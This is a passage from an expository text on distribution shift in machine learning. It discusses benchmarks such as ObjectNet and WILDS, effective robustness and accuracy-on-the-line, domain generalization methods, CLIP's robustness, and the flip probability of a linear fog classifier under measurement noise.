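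Engstrom and colleagues illustrate the size of this effect with a simplified model. Suppose the true frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution in the Flickr pool and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet. (Beta distributions are a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1.) If n workers judge each picture, a share n/(n + α + β) of the matched set follows the ImageNet distribution, as intended, and the rest still follows the Flickr distribution. With α = β = 2 and ten workers, these shares are 10/14, or 71%, and 29%. With 40 workers, the Flickr share falls to 9%, but it stays above zero for any finite number of workers.

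They then collected new judgments from 40 workers per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new images were harder to recognize. Both frequencies are higher than in the 2019 experiment, perhaps because this time the workers had to have a good record on earlier tasks. Differences between workers are less likely to explain the gap between old and new images, because the same workers saw both mixed together. The original data support the same conclusion. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

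To find out how much of the drop this explained, they reweighted the new images to match the old ones' selection frequencies. This is importance weighting again, with weights that depend on selection frequency instead of the whole input. Using the raw 40-worker frequencies reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. A statistical model that also corrected for the remaining noise reduced it to 3.6 ± 1.5 points. By this estimate, about 8 of the original 11.7 points arose because the new set contained less recognizable pictures.

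The other 3.6 points could come from tuning, from some further difference between the populations, or from bias that the correction missed, such as the bias from some workers selecting pictures more freely than others, which its model does not account for. The correction also weakens one of the earlier arguments. With it, each extra point on the old test goes with 1.01 extra points on the new one, with a margin of 0.09, so there is no longer clear evidence that later models gained more on the new images. There is still no sign that they gained less, as we would expect if models were increasingly adapted to the old test.

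The models did get more of the new images wrong, and no reanalysis changes that. But most of the drop in accuracy now appears to show that they are sensitive to how recognizable a picture is, and much less of it appears to show that they fail on new pictures of the same kind.

### Objects posed at home

Photographs shared online tend to show objects in their usual places and the right way up, and a classifier may learn to rely on this. To remove these clues, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues paid crowd workers to photograph objects in their own homes for *ObjectNet* (2019). Instructions on the worker's phone specified one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 object rotations, all chosen at random, so a teapot was as likely to be photographed in the bedroom as in the kitchen.

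Six leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, dropped in performance by 40–45% on ObjectNet, measured on the 113 categories that the two datasets share. Those scores are now mainly of historical interest, but ObjectNet's collection method solves a problem that ImageNet's makers had. They started with a picture and asked people what it showed, so they had to discard pictures on which people disagreed. ObjectNet's workers agreed to photograph a particular object, such as a teapot, before taking the picture, so its label was already known. Barbu and colleagues could therefore tell their checkers to reject a picture only if it clearly broke the rules, which kept unusual views of real teapots in the dataset.

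Workers sent in 95,824 images, and about 48% of them were excluded from the final set of 50,000 after checking. Almost a quarter of the submissions were photographs of a screen, taken by workers who didn't have the object. Another fifth came from places where many workers shared rooms, which would have repeated the same backgrounds. Barbu and colleagues had also excluded many kinds of object from the start, including beds (too hard to move), fire alarms (unsafe to handle) and people (for privacy).

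Whether ObjectNet counts as in the wild is debatable. The homes, cameras and lighting are real, but Barbu and colleagues deliberately had objects placed in unusual positions and settings, such as a chair upside down in a bathroom. This makes ObjectNet useful for testing whether a classifier depends on familiar backgrounds and positions, but not for estimating how often a household robot would recognize a chair. Nearly all the chairs in the robot's home will be upright, and their surroundings will often help identify them.

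### New hospitals, new fields and badly served groups

Benchmarks built around specific applications make it easier to say which population matters. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) worked with specialists in several fields to assemble *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets that differ between training and test in ways users would face in practice. They divided each dataset into domains, such as hospitals, cameras, countries or product reviewers.

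Five of the datasets test classifiers on domains that never occur in training, such as photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations. One dataset, of online comments, tests them on groups that do occur in training and reports worst-group accuracy. The other four combine both kinds of test. With satellite images, for instance, classifiers identify land use in later years than the training data covers, and are scored on their accuracy in the region where they do worst.

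For the online comments, the classifier has to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. Each comment's label is the majority vote of at least ten crowd workers. Average accuracy was 92.2%. Koh and colleagues also formed 16 groups based on which of eight identities (such as Muslim or female) a comment mentioned and whether it was toxic. Accuracy in the worst group was 56.0%.

The tumour dataset, Camelyon17, is a good example of testing on unseen domains. It consists of small square patches cut from microscope images of lymph nodes, taken from breast cancer patients at five hospitals. The classifier decides whether the centre of a patch contains tumour tissue, and the labels come from pathologists' outlines of the tumours. Koh and colleagues trained on three hospitals, used a fourth to choose between versions of the model, and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from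 the training hospitals and 70.3% on patches from the fifth hospital.

This gap does not have to be due to the shift alone, since patches from the fifth hospital could be harder to classify for anyone. Let A(S→T) be the accuracy of a classifier trained on population S and tested on population T. The gap then splits into two parts:

A(S→S) − A(S→T) = [A(S→S) − A(T→T)] + [A(T→T) − A(S→T)].

The first bracket compares how well a classifier can do in each population when it has trained there, so it measures the difference in difficulty. The second bracket keeps the test population the same and changes only the training data, so it measures the loss due to the shift. The same reasoning applied to the people in ImageNet, where only the comparison on a single test set made sense.

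Estimating A(T→T) properly would take as much training data from the new hospital as from the old ones. Koh and colleagues didn't have that much, so they moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine slides was 82.9% with the extra slide and 71.0% without it. This gap of 11.9 points, measured on the same test slides, is about half the original figure. The true loss from the shift is probably larger, because a classifier can't learn everything about a hospital from one slide.

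These figures are very noisy. Koh and colleagues trained each classifier ten times, changing only the random starting point, and accuracy at the new hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across runs. If the runs are independent, the 11.9-point gap has a standard error of about 3.7.

That figure covers only the randomness of training, not the choice of hospital. The dataset has more than 450,000 patches, but the test covers just one hospital, which Koh and colleagues picked because its patches looked the most different. The result therefore shows that accuracy can fall sharply at a new hospital, but doesn't estimate how far it falls at a typical one. They also balanced the patches so that half contain tumour, whereas on nearly every slide normal patches outnumber tumour patches. An accuracy of 70% on the balanced set is a poor guide to how many alarms would be correct on whole slides.

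The wheat dataset shows a similar pattern in a detection task, in which the program draws a box around each head of wheat. With training images from Europe, accuracy was 77.1% on other European images and 51.2% on images from North America and Australia, a gap of 25.9 points. Koh and colleagues then moved half of the overseas images into training and tested on the other half. Accuracy was 63.3% with the added images and 49.6% without them, a gap of 13.7 points. Local training data made little difference in Saskatoon, Canada, where accuracy was 78.3% with them and 77.1% without. In one set of images from Maricopa, Arizona, they raised accuracy from 16.0% to 34.7%, which was still poor because the light was harsh and leaves hid some of the wheat.

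Koh and colleagues held the test fixed where they had enough data and otherwise made the simpler comparison. Some of their baseline results, all with ordinary training, were:

| Task | What is new in the test | In-distribution score | Out-of-distribution score | Test held fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify animals | Cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | No |
| Identify genetic treatments of cells | Batches of experiments | 39.8 | 29.9 | Yes |
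| Find heads of wheat | Continents | 63.3 | 49.6 | Yes |
| Identify land use, worst region | Later years | 48.6 | 32.3 | Yes |
| Complete computer code | Software projects | 75.4 | 67.9 | No |

The score for animals gives rare species the same weight as common ones, and the other scores are accuracies in per cent. The simpler comparison is reasonable for the animals and the code because Koh and colleagues assigned many cameras and projects to training and test at random, so neither set should be much harder.

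Three training methods designed for distribution shift generally did no better than ordinary training, except on the online comments, where one of them raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 56.0% to 70.0%.

The ten WILDS datasets are a biased sample of real shifts. Koh and colleagues chose datasets with large drops in performance and left out others whose real shifts made little difference, including one on recognizing objects from cars in different places. This is sensible for a benchmark meant to encourage better methods, but it means WILDS doesn't show that real shifts usually reduce performance this much.

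Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) built a comparable benchmark for tabular data, *TableShift*, with 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from areas such as health care, finance and education. In one task, a model learns to predict diabetes from white respondents' answers to a US telephone survey and is tested out of distribution on respondents of other races. The label is the respondent's own report of a diagnosis, so someone with undiagnosed diabetes is labelled as not having it. If undiagnosed cases are more common in some groups, part of the measured change in accuracy will come from these labelling errors. Across the tasks, the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy tended to be larger when class frequencies changed more.

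### Images that the system can't grade

All of these benchmarks use stored cases that someone has already judged usable. In a clinic, a classifier depends on the people who take the pictures, and some pictures will be bad. Screening for diabetic retinopathy in Thailand shows how bad pictures can affect a test.

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared an algorithm with human graders on 25,326 images from a national screening programme. Unlike the images in most test sets, these came from real patients in the population the algorithm was meant to serve. But all of them were gradable, so the test did not cover patients whose photographs were too poor to assess.

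Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied a system in use. They observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics, which Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* places in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai. The system accepted only images above a certain quality, and clinics with limited resources often struggled to produce them, partly because of the poor lighting that Freiesleben and Grote mention. The developers could not have found this problem by collecting more gradable images. Because the study relied on observation and interviews, it is better evidence of how screening can go wrong than of how often it does.

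The share of ungradable images can be large, and it depends on who takes the pictures. MDedge, a medical news site, reported on another retinal screening study in which 42.5% of photographs from primary care were ungradable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. The specialty clinics had a trained eye photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care.

Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of gradable images in both settings. It would give a correct result for about 81% of all images from the specialty clinics, but only about 55% of those from primary care. Accuracy measured only on gradable images would be 95% in both settings. Excluding ungradable images could also distort the 95% figure if patients whose eyes are hard to photograph are more often ill.

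*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* describes a later trial that accounted for these patients. Between December 2018 and March 2020, a system read images from 7,651 Thai patients and gave referral recommendations on the spot. Regional specialists checked every image as a safeguard, and other retina specialists supplied the reference diagnoses. The system's accuracy for sight-threatening disease was 94.7%. In all, 31.5% of patients received a referral because they had ungradable images, signs of disease or poor eyesight. In a country with few retina specialists, the referral rate may matter as much as the accuracy, because someone must examine every patient referred.

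## What predicts and improves accuracy under shift

Developers often have to choose a classifier before they can test it in a new population, knowing only its accuracy in the old one. For many shifts, that accuracy predicts well which classifier will do better in the new population. This complicates research on robustness, because a training method can raise out-of-distribution accuracy simply by making the classifier more accurate in both populations.

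### Height above the line

To separate the two effects, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced effective robustness, which is out-of-distribution accuracy above what a model's in-distribution accuracy would lead one to expect. They took 78 ImageNet models with ordinary training and plotted each one's accuracy on a shifted test set against its accuracy on the original test set. The points lay close to a line, β, which gives the usual out-of-distribution accuracy for each in-distribution accuracy. If a model f scores acc₁(f) on the original test and acc₂(f) on the shifted one, its effective robustness is its height above the line:

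ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

The line is straight only after both accuracies are converted to logits. A logit is the logarithm of the odds of being right. Suppose a shifted test halves an ordinary model's odds of being right compared with the original test. A model with 80% accuracy has odds of 4:1, which fall to 2:1, or 66.7% accuracy. A model with 90% accuracy has odds of 9:1, which fall to 4.5:1, or 81.8% accuracy.

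Taori and colleagues give the example of two models, one that scores 80% on the original test and 75% on the shifted test, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The 90% model is slightly better on the shifted test, but its score there is 5.8 points below what the line above predicts for an ordinary model with the same original accuracy. The 80% model is 8.3 points above its predicted score.

Of these two models, the one that scores 76% is still the better choice for the shifted data. Effective robustness can increase when a model gets worse. If an ordinary model scores 80% on the original test and 66.7% on the shifted one, replacing a random half of its answers with random guesses among 1,000 classes lowers those scores to about 40% and 33.3%. An ordinary model with 40% accuracy on the original test would score 25% on the shifted one, so the degraded model has an effective robustness of 8.3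 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, which is the change in a model's out-of-distribution accuracy when a technique is applied to it. A useful technique should improve both effective and relative robustness.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 86 with some technique meant to increase robustness and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet contains. Some test sets, including the re-collected ImageNet, ObjectNet and frames from videos, had natural shifts, meaning that nobody had altered the images. Others had synthetic shifts, such as blur, simulated fog and adversarial changes (small alterations computed to cause errors).

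Several techniques gave substantial effective robustness on corrupted images, but this seldom carried over to natural shifts. Across the models not trained in the ordinary way, the correlation between effective robustness on corruptions and on the re-collected ImageNet was only 0.24. Only training on larger and more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. One model trained with 300 million extra images lost 7.5 points on the re-collected ImageNet, where the line predicted a loss of 8.6. Another model trained on the same images was slightly below the line.

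There were exceptions. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, one method of training on heavily distorted pictures gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Models trained to withstand adversarial changes also did better than expected on neighbouring video frames, by an average of 6.7 points on one dataset. But their accuracy there was on average 8.5 points lower than that of comparable models without this training. Neighbouring frames differ only slightly, as do a picture and its adversarial version, which may explain why some robustness carried over. A synthetic test may be informative about a natural shift that resembles it, but an average over many corruptions gives little information about natural shifts in general.

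### Where the line holds and where it breaks

*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same pattern in other datasets, using more than 3,000 models. To measure how well a straight line fits, it used R², the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for. The accuracies are on a probit scale, which is much like the logit scale.

| Training data | What is new in the test | R² |
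|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Images collected again | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | Images collected again | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images | Later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photos, models pretrained on ImageNet | Cameras | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photos, models trained from scratch | Cameras | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise in each pixel | 0.44 |

Where the fit was good, old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern neural networks. Models trained on as little as 1% of CIFAR-10 were less accurate in both populations but stayed on the line. More data of the same kind therefore improves accuracy in both populations without adding effective robustness.

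Ben-David and colleagues' bound allows a wide range of accuracies in the new population. The line relating accuracy in the old population to accuracy in the new one gives a far more precise prediction, but drawing it requires testing a set of models on labelled data from the new population. A developer with no labels from a new airport can reasonably hope that the best rule at the old airport will also be the best at the new one, but can't tell how accurate it will be.

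Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why a line might appear. Take two equally common classes, y = 1 and y = −1, whose inputs are normally distributed around μ and −μ with the same spread σ in all d directions. A linear classifier multiplies the features by weights θ, adds them up and predicts the class from the sign of the total. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / σ|θ|), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let a shift multiply μ by α, add to it a component of length β in a random direction Δ, and multiply the spread by γ. The same calculation gives

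Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + (β/γσ) (θ·Δ/|θ|).

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly at right angles to θ, so the last term is close to zero. That leaves a straight line whose slope, α/γ, is the same for every linear classifier. With a slope of 0.7, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy falls to 91.9%, and one with 84.1% falls to 75.8%.

The derivation also suggests when the line should fail. It assumes that the classifier's weights are unrelated to the direction of the shift. Pretraining on other data could break this assumption if those data contain information about the shift, and the resulting models could then lie above the line. The derivation also assumes that the spread changes by the same factor in every direction. Random pixel noise breaks this assumption because it adds equal variance in all directions, which swamps features that vary little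 and barely affects features that vary a lot. Two classifiers that rely on different features can therefore be equally accurate on clean pictures but differ widely in accuracy on noisy ones.

Miller and colleagues tested this explanation by adding noise with the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 images. R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93, which is good evidence that the pattern of the noise matters. Clean accuracy predicts accuracy under ordinary pixel noise on CIFAR-10 poorly, even though it predicts accuracy on re-collected photographs almost perfectly.

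The tumour images in WILDS did not produce a precise line. Among models with 95% accuracy at the known hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this variation, and strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) only reduced it. A hospital choosing between such models could not rely on their accuracy at other hospitals.

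The relation can even reverse, so that the models with the best in-distribution accuracy do worst out of distribution. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, produced this effect by combining mislabelled training data with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task. A model that has to fit every training label can't fit the wrong ones using the relevant features, so it memorizes those cases using nuisance features and gives these features too much weight. The resulting errors may be rare in the old population, but a shift in the nuisance features can make them common.

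Suppose a linear classifier gives a case a score of 2, where any positive score is correct. It gives 100 nuisance features a weight of 0.1 each, and a shift moves each feature by 0.3 in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by 100 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3, to −1, and the prediction is now wrong. With only 10 such features, the score would fall to 1.7 and the prediction would still be correct. Sanyal and colleagues' theorem relies on the same conditions: many nuisance weights that aren't too small, a shift that pushes against them on average, and scores close enough to zero to change sign.

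When some training labels are wrong, more data can lower out-of-distribution accuracy, because a larger dataset with the same rate of labelling errors has more errors to memorize. In a simulation with one relevant feature, 299 nuisance features and some wrong labels, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered out-of-distribution accuracy.

Sanyal and colleagues also trained more than 400 neural networks on satellite images in which they had linked the label to the geographic region and introduced label noise with probability 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. The relation stayed positive without label noise, or when the networks stopped short of fitting every label. The experiment shows that the relation can reverse, but because real datasets seldom have so many wrong labels,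 it does not show that reversals are common. Developers still have reason to check whether a model has memorized labelling errors before they use its in-distribution accuracy to predict its out-of-distribution accuracy.

### Training methods for shift

Ordinary training, also called empirical risk minimization, minimizes the average loss over the training cases. Researchers have proposed many alternatives for use when the training data come from several domains, such as hospitals or cameras. Most are designed to find something constant across the training domains, in the hope that it will also hold in a new one.

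Invariant risk minimization looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every domain. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with a cause C, an outcome Y and an effect Z. C has standard deviation E, which differs between domains. Y is C plus noise that also has standard deviation E, and Z is Y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best prediction of Y from both features is 0.5C + 0.5Z in a domain with E = 1, but 0.2C + 0.8Z in a domain with E = 2. The best prediction from C alone is C in both domains. Ordinary training would use Z because it improves the predictions, whereas invariant risk minimization should drop Z because the best weight on it varies between domains.

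Group distributionally robust optimization gives more weight to the domains with the largest errors. Suppose one fog rule is wrong in 5% of daytime hours and 30% of night hours, and a second is wrong in 12% and 15%. If 90% of the training hours are in the daytime, ordinary training selects the first rule, because its average error is 7.5%, compared with 12.3% for the second. The group method selects the second rule, because its worst error is 15% instead of 30%.

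Domain-adversarial training adds a second network that learns to predict the domain from the main network's features. The main network learns to classify the cases while making the domain as hard to predict as possible. If it succeeds, its features have similar distributions across domains, which reduces the divergence in the bound by Ben-David and colleagues. But it may increase λ, another term in that bound. In the X-ray data, pneumonia was far more common at one hospital than at the other, so any feature that detects pneumonia also helps to identify the hospital. Removing all information about the hospital would therefore remove useful information about the disease.

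Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared these methods with ordinary training under equal conditions. Their testbed, DomainBed, had seven image datasets and nine training methods. They held out one domain at a time for testing, tried 20 random settings of each method, and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

The results depended on how they chose among the 20 settings. One option used labelled data held back from the training domains. Another used labelled data from the test domain, which a developer facing an unknown population would not have. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

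| Training method | Settings chosen on training domains | Settings chosen on test domain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 68.9 |
| Invariant risk minimization | 66.0 | 69.2 |
| Group distributionally robust optimization | 65.5 | 68.4 |
| Domain-adversarial training | 66.4 | 68.2 |

None of the specialized methods beat ordinary training by more than a percentage point on average, whichever way the settings were chosen. The choice mattered more on Coloured MNIST, where the relation between a digit's colour and its label changes from one domain to the next. Invariant risk minimization scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5% when settings were chosen on the test domain, but they scored 51.8% and 52.0% when settings were chosen on the training domains. The method could ignore the colour with the right settings, but those settings couldn't be identified from the training domains.

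Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results suggest that earlier papers had compared new methods with poorly tuned ordinary training. *ERM++* (2023) supports this, reporting that with further tuning, ordinary training outperformed all the recent leading methods on DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't conclude that the specialized methods can never help. They also question some of the datasets, since anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would probably collect some labelled cartoons instead of training only on photographs.

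The same pattern appears in weather data. *Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) compared ordinary training with nine alternatives on predicting numerical values from tabular data, including air temperature. With ordinary training, the average temperature error rose by almost 29%, from 1.35 °C in familiar climates to 1.74 °C in new ones. In the new climates, the error was 1.73 °C with group distributionally robust optimization, 1.74 °C with invariant risk minimization and 1.77 °C with domain-adversarial training. The differences between the three lowest of these errors are within the variation between runs.

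Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2022), in *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, tested whether unlabelled data from the new population, which show how its inputs differ, improve accuracy. They added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets and tested several methods, including domain-adversarial training and self-training, in which a model labels the new examples and then trains on those labels. Many methods did no better than ordinary training without the extra data. The only clear improvements were on the tumour and satellite images, and the methods that achieved them relied heavily on data augmentation, which is harder to do for text or molecules.

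This is disappointing but not very surprising, since unlabelled inputs can't reveal a change in p(y|x). Also, in self-training, a model that is wrong about most of the new cases learns from mostly wrong labels.

### Models trained on web-scale data

The first large gains on natural shifts came from changing the training data. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for images and another for text. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images from the web and the text that accompanied them, so that an image and its own text get similar outputs and mismatched pairs get different ones. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a teapot" and picks the closest match. It can therefore sort pictures into ImageNet's categories without training on ImageNet's labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification.

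*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, reports that zero-shot models reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and under natural shifts by up to 75%. On the re-collected ImageNet, CLIP models lost about 6 points, half as much as most earlier models did.

Part of the explanation could be that CLIP has no home advantage. A model trained on ImageNet can learn patterns peculiar to ImageNet, which raise its accuracy only there. Suppose two models both score 70% on a shifted test, but one scores 82% on ImageNet because of such patterns and the other scores 76%. The second would have higher effective robustness without being any better on the shifted test. Miller and colleagues found some evidence of a home advantage when they had ImageNet models classify CIFAR-10 images without any training on CIFAR-10. These models lost some accuracy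 on the re-collected CIFAR-10 images, but less than models trained on CIFAR-10.

This can't be the whole explanation, because *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP models were also more accurate in absolute terms than the corresponding standard models on the natural shifts it tested, except the re-collected ImageNet. On the benchmark's other tests, CLIP was generally no more robust than standard models.

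CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, including the amount of data, the kind of images, the use of text and the training objective. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tried to separate these causes. The researchers recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training images. They then trained one set of models on these images with the text and another on the same images with class labels. On most natural shifts, both sets followed the same line, so training with text made no difference when the images were the same. Neither set came close to CLIP's robustness.

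They also ran the opposite test, keeping the varied web images and removing nearly all of the language. Using about 15 million Flickr images, they trained a network on the pictures alone, then taught it ImageNet's categories with the 1.7 million images whose title or description contained exactly one category name. The network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, while a CLIP model trained on the same collection scored 37.9% and 19.9%. The two models had similar effective robustness, so the robustness seems to come from the images.

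Text could still matter indirectly, because it lets developers use varied images that nobody has labelled. Researchers disagreed at the time about the role of captions. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) cites other experiments in which models trained with captions did better than image-only models after further training on new tasks, provided that the dataset was large enough and the captions were descriptive and consistent. But accuracy on new tasks is different from effective robustness. Later evidence also suggests that the robustness comes from the images. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) found that CLIP models pretrained on any of several large web collections were robust to natural shifts, but those pretrained on the captioned ImageNet images were not. Further training on ImageNet reduced the robustness of the web-trained models but did not remove it.

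If the images are responsible, there are two possible explanations. Varied images might teach a model more general features, which would also help with shifts absent from its training data. Or the web images might include sketches, paintings and odd camera angles like those in the shifted tests. In that case, a test of sketches is out of distribution for a model trained on ImageNet but not for CLIP, and CLIP's score on it is closer to ordinary in-distribution accuracy. Fang and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations, because their experiments compare whole collections. A more direct test would compare models trained on the same web collection with and without the pictures that resemble the test sets.

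Which explanation is right matters little for classifying sketches, but it matters much more for a change that is rare on the web, such as an unusual fault in a medical scanner. If CLIP's advantage comes from similar pictures in its training data, it should shrink or disappear on images with that fault.

### How conclusions change with the size of the shift

In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) made ten noisy versions of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adding steadily more random noise to the pixels. They then compared networks trained from scratch with pretrained networks, including CLIP, in which they retrained only the final layer on the digits.

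All of these networks were about equally accurate on clean digits, but at the lowest level of noise, one CLIP network's accuracy dropped over 40 points more than that of its counterpart trained from scratch. When Li and colleagues rotated the digits instead, the pretrained networks were only slightly less accurate than those trained from scratch at small angles, and much more accurate at large ones. They suspect that random pixel noise is very rare in CLIP's training data and that rotation is more common. This fits the view that CLIP's robustness depends on what its training data cover, but it isn't conclusive, because they didn't count the noisy or rotated pictures in that data, and retraining more than the final layer might have given different results.

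Their main finding is that a comparison at one level of noise may not hold at the next. They trained networks on clean and very slightly noisy digits, using ordinary training and more than 20 specialized methods, and selected the networks that did best at the fourth noise level. With a small network, the CAD method scored 94.1% at that level and Mixup scored 93.2%. Two levels higher, Mixup scored 69.2% and CAD 58.6%. A larger network with ordinary training fell from 97.4% to 54.8% between the same two levels. A benchmark that stopped at the fourth level would have ranked CAD slightly above Mixup and would not have shown these drops.

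Training on a severe shift doesn't always protect against a mild one. Training on both clean and very noisy digits made networks more robust at all the lower noise levels, but training on strongly rotated digits could reduce accuracy on slightly rotated ones. With photographs altered to look poorly lit, training on the darkest images lowered accuracy even on the unaltered photographs. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing at several degrees of shift. This is easy when a program creates the shift, but harder with real shifts, because researchers can't set how much one hospital differs from the others.

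### Scoring quality and stability separately

One way to get controlled shifts from real data is to split an existing dataset by some property of its cases. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) does this with about 45,000 recorded traffic scenes. The task is to predict the paths of road users rather than a class, but the scoring would also work for classifiers. The three benchmarks respectively hold out the scenes with the most irrelevant road users, the scenes most relevant to safety, and those with unusual road layouts.

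Each model gets separate scores for quality and stability. Quality compares its errors with those of a naive model that knows neither the map nor the positions of other road users. Stability compares them with the same model's own errors when the scenes are split at random. In both cases, the score is the reference error divided by the model's error, so higher is better. For example, on the held-out safety-relevant scenes, a model called Wayformer missed the final position by 2.36 m, compared with 11.29 m for the naive model, which gives a ratio of about 4.8. Its own error with a random split was 2.33 m, which gives a stability ratio of 0.99. The full scores combine several measures of error and also include familiar scenes. Averaged over the three benchmarks, they are:

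| Model | Quality | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive model | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The naive model is the most stable and by far the least accurate. It ignores the map and other road users, so changes in them affect it less. A developer who compared models only by how much their performance fell would choose the worst one. Navarro and colleagues also note that a weak predictor may degrade little because its performance was already low.

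Stability scores mix the effect of the shift with differences in difficulty, as the simpler comparisons in WILDS do. For example, the naive model scores 1.19 on the benchmark with unusual road layouts, which means it did better there than with a random split. The held-out roads were mostly long and straight, so their paths may have been easier to predict. Navarro and colleagues also trained each model only once per benchmark, so small differences such as 0.97 against 0.99 could be due to chance.

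"Stability" here describes how well a model maintains its average performance when the mix of scenes changes. It differs from the prediction stability defined earlier, which concerns noise in a single input. A model could have the same average error in both sets of scenes even if a small sensor error would change many of its individual predictions.

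## How measurement noise affects one prediction

To calculate the flip probability of a single fog warning, one needs the classifier, the recorded input and a model of the noise.

### Defining the flip probability

Let e be the noise, a random change to the recorded input x, and let q(e|x) be its probability density, which can differ from one input to the next. The flip probability is

flip(x) = ∫ 1[f(x + e) ≠ f(x)] q(e|x) de.

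The term 1[…] equals 1 if the noisy input gets a different class from the original and 0 otherwise. The integral is therefore the probability that noise changes the prediction. Prediction stability is 1 − flip(x).

Both versions of Scher and Trügler's paper misprint this formula. The first leaves out the density, and the revised version divides by a term that does not belong there. Schweimer and Scher (2022), in *Quantifying probabilistic robustness of tree-based classifiers against natural distortions*, which builds on that paper, also leave out the density. Without it, the integral measures the size of the region where the class changes instead of the chance of landing there. For the fog rule, this region is half of an infinite plane, so the "probability" would be infinite. The errors do not affect the results, because both papers weight the noise correctly in their calculations. Webb,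 Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, had already printed the integral with its density.

Some papers, such as *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), define a similar measure, probabilistic robustness, as the probability that a noisy input gets the correct class, whether or not that was the class originally predicted. The two measures are equal when the original prediction is right. If the fog rule misses a real fog, and would also miss it in 99% of noisy copies of the reading, the prediction has a stability of 99% but a probabilistic robustness of 1%.

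The definition of flip probability centres the noise on the recorded reading, but a real sensor adds its error to an unknown true value. Whether this difference matters depends on how common each possible true value is, which the section "Does the distinction hold?" discusses.

### A formula for flat boundaries

For some classifiers, the integral has a simple solution. A linear classifier compares a score, the weighted sum of the features s = w·x, with a threshold t. Noise changes the score by w·e. Suppose e is normally distributed with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which lists the variance of each feature's error and how the errors vary together. Then w·e is also normal, with mean zero and variance wᵀΣw. The class changes only if w·e carries the score across the threshold, which takes a movement of at least |s − t| in one particular direction. So

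stability = Φ(|s − t| / √(wᵀΣw)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as before. What counts is how far the score is from its threshold, measured in standard deviations of the noise in that score.

In the fog rule, air temperature has a weight of 1 and dew point a weight of −1, so the score is the gap between them. The threshold is 2.0 °C, and a recorded gap of 2.6 °C gives no warning. If the noise in the gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the reading is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 standard deviations from the threshold, and the prediction flips with probability 1 − Φ(1.2) = 0.115. If the standard deviation is 0.2 °C, the reading is 3 standard deviations from the threshold and the probability falls to 0.00135, so a sensor 2.5 times as precise makes this flip about 85 times less likely.

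| Recorded gap | Prediction | Flip probability, noise of 0.5 °C | Flip probability, noise of 0.2 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 °C | Fog | 0.0007 | Practically zero |
| 1.9 °C | Fog | 0.42 | 0.31 |
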